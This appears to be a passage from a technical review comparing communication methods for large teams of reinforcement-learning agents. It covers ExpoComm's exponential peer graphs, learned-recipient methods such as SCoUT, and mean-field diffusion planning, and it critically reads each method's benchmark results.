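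In the line of ten robots, the distances would be 1, 2, 4 and 8. The colour could reach robot 10 through robot 9 in two rounds and 80 messages, instead of nine rounds and 162 messages. It would also fade much less. If each robot averaged its vector equally with the one it received, robot 1's vector would have a weight of 1/16 in robot 10's after four one-peer steps, compared with 1/13,122 after nine rounds along the line. But this only works if robots 1 and 9 can contact each other directly. The exponential graph ignores physical distance, and Li and colleagues count every message the same, however far it travels.

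Exponential graphs come from distributed training, in which many machines train copies of one neural network and regularly average them. *Exponential Graph is Provably Efficient for Decentralized Deep Training* (2021) proves that the one-peer graph gives the exact average after $\log_2 n$ steps if the number of machines, $n$, is a power of two. *Revisiting 1-peer exponential graph for enhancing decentralized learning efficiency* (Niwa, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) points out that this fails for any other $n$. With 100 agents, seven steps of averaging produce 128 equal shares, so 28 agents count twice and 72 count once. This is enough for ExpoComm, which only needs every agent's information to arrive.

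### Memory and a shared picture

ExpoComm's agents exchange one round of messages per time step, so with 100 agents, information can be up to seven steps old when it arrives. To retain earlier information, each agent at every step combines its previous message with those it received and sends the result. The one-peer version combines messages with a recurrent network, and the static version uses attention.

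The reward alone may be too weak a signal to teach agents what to put in their messages, so ExpoComm adds an auxiliary loss to the Q-learning error, with a weight of 0.1. If the global state $s^t$ is available in training, a small network $f$ has to predict it from each agent's message $m_i^t$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}=\mathbb E\,\big\|s^t-f(m_i^t)\big\|^2$$

Training then pushes the messages to describe the whole situation. The agents don't need $f$ afterwards.

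If no suitable global state is available, ExpoComm compares messages with each other. Two agents' messages from the same time step should be similar, and messages from distant time steps should differ:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cont}}=-\ln\frac{\exp(m_i\cdot m_j/0.07)}{\exp(m_i\cdot m_j/0.07)+\sum_{k=1}^{20}\exp(m_i\cdot m'_k/0.07)}$$

Here $m_i$ and $m_j$ come from the same time step, the 20 messages $m'_k$ come from other times, and all of them have length 1. If the matching pair has a dot product of 0.9 and the others 0.5, the loss is 0.06. If all the messages are identical, the loss is $\ln 21=3.04$, so unlike DG-MAPPO's alignment loss, it doesn't favour constant messages. But messages that contained only the current time would also get a low loss, because they would match across agents and differ across time steps.

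Both losses push the agents towards one shared summary. That helps if all agents need the same overview, but makes it harder to send a peer information that only that peer needs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ExpoComm may do worse in tasks that need such targeted messages.

They also removed the memory and the auxiliary loss, one at a time, in one game and two infrastructure tasks. Removing the memory hurt performance most in the game, where events at different times are strongly related. Without the auxiliary loss, communication could make decisions worse.

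### Four graphs at equal budgets

Li and colleagues compared four ways of choosing peers. They tested each method with a budget of one peer per agent and with a budget of $\lceil\log_2 N\rceil$ peers per agent, which is five for 20 agents and seven for 100.

| Graph | How it chooses peers | What it needs | ExpoComm's auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, with TarMAC's attention | By distance | Positions | No |
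| CommFormer | By learned scores for every pair | A lot of GPU memory | No |
| Random | By chance | Nothing | Yes |
| Exponential | By fixed distances on the ring | A number for each agent | Yes |

The random graph is the most useful comparison, because it differs from ExpoComm only in its links. If ExpoComm beats the nearest-neighbour method, the reason could be the graph or the auxiliary loss. Li and colleagues kept most settings the same for all methods and chose between two learning rates for each method except CommFormer. For CommFormer, they used the best learning rate from its official code, which its developers had tuned on other tasks.

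Six of the tests ran on MAgent. In Adversarial Pursuit, 25, 45 or 61 agents tried to tag fleeing opponents. In Battle, 20, 42 or 64 agents fought an equally large army. The opponents used policies that Li and colleagues had pretrained with independent Q-learning. The agents could see only a small area, which makes communication more useful.

ExpoComm did best overall with both budgets. Li and colleagues report that the one-peer version led in most of their twelve tests. It led in only two of the six infrastructure tests, so most of its wins must have been in MAgent. At the same budget, a few long links seem to have been more useful in MAgent than links to the nearest agents, but the auxiliary loss may explain part of that advantage.

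Li and colleagues also tested CommNet, which needs a central point to average all agents' messages. It did about as well as ExpoComm in Adversarial Pursuit. They take this as a sign that a view of the whole field helps in this game, which would also explain why nearest neighbours did worse there.

### Maintaining a hundred components

The other six tests used Infrastructure Management Planning (IMP), a benchmark based on engineering problems. Each agent looks after one component and decides at every step whether to inspect it, repair it or do nothing. Components deteriorate over time, and the team has to keep the risk of system failure low without spending too much. In two of the tasks, the system works as long as enough of its components do. Components deteriorate independently in one of these tasks. In the other, their deterioration is correlated, so inspecting one component can also give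 information about others. The third task is an offshore wind farm.

The scores compare the team's discounted reward $x$ with the reward $H$ of a rule written by experts:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{x-H}{|H|}$$

A score of 0 means the agents did as well as the experts' rule. For the correlated task with 100 components, $H$ is −194, so a score of 19.2 corresponds to a reward of about −157. The table shows averages over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets. QMIX is the same learning algorithm without communication.

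| Task | QMIX | Random, 1 peer | Random, 6 or 7 peers | ExpoComm, 1 peer | ExpoComm, 6 or 7 peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated, 50 | 26.4 (3.4) | 24.9 (3.8) | 26.6 (2.0) | 27.3 (2.3) | 28.3 (2.5) |
| Correlated, 50 | 24.8 (4.2) | 34.6 (9.7) | 34.8 (5.1) | 43.8 (6.3) | 40.0 (3.2) |
| Wind farm, 50 | 62.5 (3.5) | 63.0 (3.0) | 61.7 (4.6) | 64.7 (0.3) | 65.2 (0.5) |
| Uncorrelated, 100 | 12.9 (6.9) | 21.9 (6.0) | 18.4 (12.9) | 27.3 (13.3) | 27.8 (5.7) |
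| Correlated, 100 | −40.2 (96.4) | −65.1 (65.1) | 9.8 (32.3) | 19.2 (23.9) | 17.3 (22.7) |
| Wind farm, 100 | 65.6 (0.5) | 66.7 (0.5) | 65.9 (0.9) | 65.3 (1.3) | 66.2 (0.4) |

The most striking gap is also one of the least certain. In the correlated task with 100 components, one-peer ExpoComm scored 19.2 and QMIX scored −40.2, but the runs varied so much that this 59-point gap has a standard error of about 44. With 50 components, the gap is only 19 points but more than five times its standard error, so it is much better evidence that communication helps when the components deteriorate together.

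Communication hardly matters in the wind farm with 100 components, where random links narrowly scored best and all the methods were within 1.5 points of each other.

At equal budgets, ExpoComm beat random links in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Many of the individual gaps could be luck, but their consistent direction suggests that the exponential graph is somewhat better. One likely reason is that every agent in the one-peer exponential graph always has exactly one listener. If each of 100 agents instead listens to one random peer, a given agent has a 37% chance of having no listener at each step.

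CommNet fell far behind with 100 components. In the wind farm it scored 34.7 (5.3), about half as much as QMIX, which has no communication. CommNet also lacks ExpoComm's memory and auxiliary loss, but averaging all agents' messages equally was clearly worse here than not communicating.

The table contains neither a nearest-neighbour graph nor a learned one. IMP has no positions, so the nearest-neighbour rule can't be applied. Li and colleagues excluded every method that needed more than 40 GB of GPU memory, including CommFormer. Much of the memory goes into handling all pairs of agents. One attention head over 100 agents stores 10,000 weights per time step, 25 times as many as over 20 agents, and training needs them for whole batches of episodes. CommFormer's exclusion reflects how much memory it needs for training at this size and is not evidence that its agents would make worse decisions.

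### Larger teams without retraining

A rule-based graph works for any number of agents. Li and colleagues trained policies for Battle with 20, 42 or 64 agents, then tested them against each other in armies of up to 121. CommFormer couldn't be included because its links are tied to particular agents. ExpoComm and random links both transferred better than nearest neighbours and independent Q-learning, and ExpoComm beat random links on the smaller budget.

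Li and colleagues attribute this to the auxiliary loss, which makes messages reflect the whole situation. The success of random links supports this explanation, since those agents trained with the same loss. But the results show only which method won more of 200 games, so 101 wins count as much as 200. Two equally good armies would often, by chance, finish 7 or more wins away from an even split.

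Transfer can fail completely when the graph defines the task. In October 2026, Marzi, Hendawy and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents that have to move into a formation. All of them know one agent's target position and must work out the others from a graph. They used InforMARL, whose policies had worked with 15 agents after training with three in Nayak and colleagues' tests. The table shows how often the agents reached the right formation, as medians over five runs:

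| Training | Test with 3 agents | Test with 5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | 100% | 0% |
| 5 agents | 1.6% | 100% |
| 3 agents, then 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 agents, then 3 | 100% | 0% |

The policies failed at the other size, and learning the second formation made them forget the first. In Nayak and colleagues' task, every agent knew its own goal, so adding agents only made the space more crowded. In the formation task, changing the graph changes the targets, so rules learned on one graph are wrong on the other.

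After the first task, Marzi and colleagues freeze the part of the network that processes the graph and train only the part that chooses actions. In a sequence of six tasks with three to seven agents, this generally improved standard methods for preventing forgetting, but by the end the agents solved only about 69% of episodes across the six tasks. Freezing the graph network before any training lowered that to 38%, so the first task teaches it something useful. The teams were small, and the results show a problem with changing structure more than with team size.

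### Learned recipients against exponential links

In March 2026, Vora and colleagues compared ExpoComm with SCoUT, their method in which each agent learns when to send a message and to whom. They trained every method directly at each team size for 4 million steps, again against opponents that had already learned to play by independent Q-learning. The table shows the percentage of Battle games won, with the average percentage of opponents eliminated in brackets:

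| Agents per side | SCoUT | ExpoComm, one-peer | ExpoComm, static | CommFormer | Independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 (95) | 0 (11) | 0 (3) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 64 | 100 (98) | 95 (94) | 0 (1) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 81 | 100 (99) | 96 (72) | 60 (57) | 0 (0) | 0 (7) |
| 100 | 100 (99) | 96 (75) | 65 (36) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

SCoUT won every game and won faster. With 100 agents per side, it eliminated half of the opponents in 31 steps on average, while one-peer ExpoComm took 101 steps in the games where it reached that point. At first sight, these results clearly favor learned recipients over a fixed graph.

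But the two methods also learn differently. SCoUT uses PPO with a central critic, and Vora and colleagues did not test that combination without communication. Their only test without communication used independent Q-learning, which never won a game even though its opponents had learned with the same algorithm. Q-learning seems to have great difficulty learning against an opponent that is already strong, and Li and colleagues also used it for ExpoComm in their MAgent tests. The percentages come from 20 evaluation seeds per trained policy, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

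The CommFormer column also needs careful reading, because some of its runs did not finish. After six days, it had completed about half of its training with 81 agents and about 35% with 100 agents, although it had roughly four times as long as SCoUT. With 20 and 64 agents it finished training and still eliminated nobody, so slow training was not its only problem, though better tuning might have improved those results.

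The static and one-peer versions process messages differently: one uses attention and the other a recurrent memory. This difference is a more likely cause of the static version's poor results than its fixed neighbours. Vora and colleagues conclude from those results that fixed neighbours are too restrictive in a moving battle, but by Li and colleagues' definition, the static graph contains every link that the one-peer graph ever uses, so its agents could hear from more peers at every step.

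A second task shows which parts of SCoUT matter. In Pursuit, a group of agents has to surround targets that move at random, and in open space it takes four agents to catch one. The table shows the percentage of targets caught in 500 steps:

| Pursuers | SCoUT | Without credit for single messages | Without groups | ExpoComm, one-peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94 | 72 | 57 | 86 |
| 40 | 93 | 18 | 10 | 58 |
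| 60 | 89 | 28 | 14 | 62 |
| 80 | 90 | 29 | 37 | 72 |
| 100 | 88 | 58 | 41 | 69 |

Both reduced versions of SCoUT did worse than ExpoComm at every size. So letting agents choose their recipients isn't enough to beat a fixed graph. With dozens of agents, the choice pays off only if training can work out which messages were useful. (The version without groups also lacks SCoUT's group-based critic, so its results can't be put down to communication alone.)

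A SCoUT policy trained with 64 agents can't simply be used with 100, because its network has one output for each possible recipient. ExpoComm avoids this drawback.

### Thousands of interchangeable agents

Li, Wang and Jin's Mean-Field Diffuser, from May 2026, assumes that all agents are alike and that each is affected only by how the whole population is distributed over the possible states, so it doesn't choose peers for each agent. The agents learn offline, from recordings of earlier episodes.

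The method plans with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic example in many small steps. Here an example is an agent's trajectory $\tau_i$, its sequence of future states and actions. At each step, the network adjusts the trajectory by

$$A(\tau_i)+\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}K(\tau_i,\tau_j)\,B(\tau_i,\tau_j)$$

where $A$ depends on the agent's own trajectory and the sum adds the influence of the population. The weight $K$ plays a role similar to an attention weight. Dividing by $N-1$ means that no single peer matters much in a large population. For soft attention this dilution was a problem, but here it follows from the assumption that only the population as a whole matters.

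To save computation, the method starts with about $\sqrt N$ trajectories for $N$ agents, or about 100 for 10,000 agents, and increases their number as the noise decreases. Each agent carries out only the first action of its plan, and the method then plans again.

Li, Wang and Jin prove that the error from treating agents as a population is at most proportional to $H^2/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of agents and $H$ is the number of steps planned ahead. Increasing the number of agents from 100 to 10,000 reduces this bound to a tenth, while planning twice as far ahead quadruples it.

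The table shows results with 1,000 agents and recordings of half-trained policies. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the expert policy. In the Ising task, agents on a grid earn rewards for matching their neighbours.

| Method | Ising | Battle | Gaussian Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan for all agents (Joint Diffuser) | 58.7 | 37.6 | 49.2 |
| Attention between agents (MADiff) | 64.2 | 42.4 | 54.0 |
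| Each agent plans alone (Independent Diffuser) | 74.3 | 49.8 | 46.3 |
| Mean-field Q-learning, offline | 83.5 | 62.1 | 71.6 |
| Mean-Field Diffuser | 87.9 | 75.8 | 83.5 |

Mean-Field Diffuser led in 10 of 12 settings with 1,000 agents and in 11 of 12 with 10,000. Removing the population term lowered its score by 11.7 points in Ising and by 40.8 in Gaussian Squeeze, where the reward depends on the team's total. MADiff got worse beyond 500 agents and scored below 20 with 10,000, so attention across the whole population failed at this scale. But using an average is not enough by itself, since two other methods whose critics used the population's average action also fell below 20.

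The tests suit mean-field methods, partly because mean-field Q-learning produced the recordings. Li, Wang and Jin also found that considering only 50 to 100 agents was enough to get the best results with 10,000, which suggests that these tasks are simpler than their size implies. The Battle map they describe has 2,025 cells, too few to hold 10,000 agents at one per cell, so the largest battles presumably used a bigger map. Each agent's plan depends on the state of the whole population, which robots with short-range radios couldn't observe.

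### Which method for which task?

Wittner reviewed 29 publications on communication and concluded that no method is best for every problem. Tests with large teams also suggest this, and the best choice depends mainly on where the information an agent needs comes from.

If effects spread along roads, pipes or cables, an agent's neighbours on the map are good candidates for the agents it should get information from. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* makes the general point that information from nearby agents is often enough when the dynamics are mostly local. Learning can then narrow the choice further. In *Bayesian Ego-graph Inference for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Duan, Lu and Xuan (2025) had each traffic signal learn which of its road neighbours to use information from at a given moment. Their method, BayesG, uses Gumbel-softmax to keep or drop each neighbour,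 and adds a penalty that grows as the probability of keeping a neighbour moves away from a default. With a default of 0.5, for example, a probability of 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.37.

BayesG got higher rewards than six other methods on five simulated road networks, the largest with 167 junctions. All the methods used the same basic learning algorithm and had access to the same neighbours, and the results are averages over five runs. BayesG decides which links between neighbours to keep. If each junction in the largest network has four neighbours, that means 668 links, compared with 27,722 if every junction could link to every other. On networks of 28 and 51 junctions, learning which neighbours to keep also worked better than keeping them all, and dropping neighbours at random did much worse than either.

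Choosing links at random worked fairly well in IMP but very badly in traffic, probably because losing a particular link matters more in traffic. A signal that loses its link to the junction to its east may have no other source of information about the cars coming from there. In IMP, the agents need an overview of the whole system, and it doesn't matter much which peers they get it from.

For tasks that need such an overview, ExpoComm has the best evidence with 50 to 100 agents, as long as any two agents can contact each other. It needs little communication, and a designer can add agents without changing the rule.

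Learned recipients make more sense when agents have different jobs. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested a learned order of communication. When identical predators hunted prey, shuffling that order made hardly any difference. When some agents specialised in finding the prey and others in capturing it, the learned graph had a clear advantage. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a learned hierarchy with fixed graphs shaped like a star, a path, a ring and a complete network. All had access to the same total information, but in the larger systems the hierarchy did better than every fixed graph, and the complete graph sometimes made training unstable. SCoUT's results suggest that learned recipients can also work with 100 agents, although those agents were all of one type.

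Mean-field methods are the only ones here with results for thousands of agents. They suit large groups of interchangeable agents but are a bad choice when a single distant agent can decide the outcome, such as an unmarked striker in robot football.
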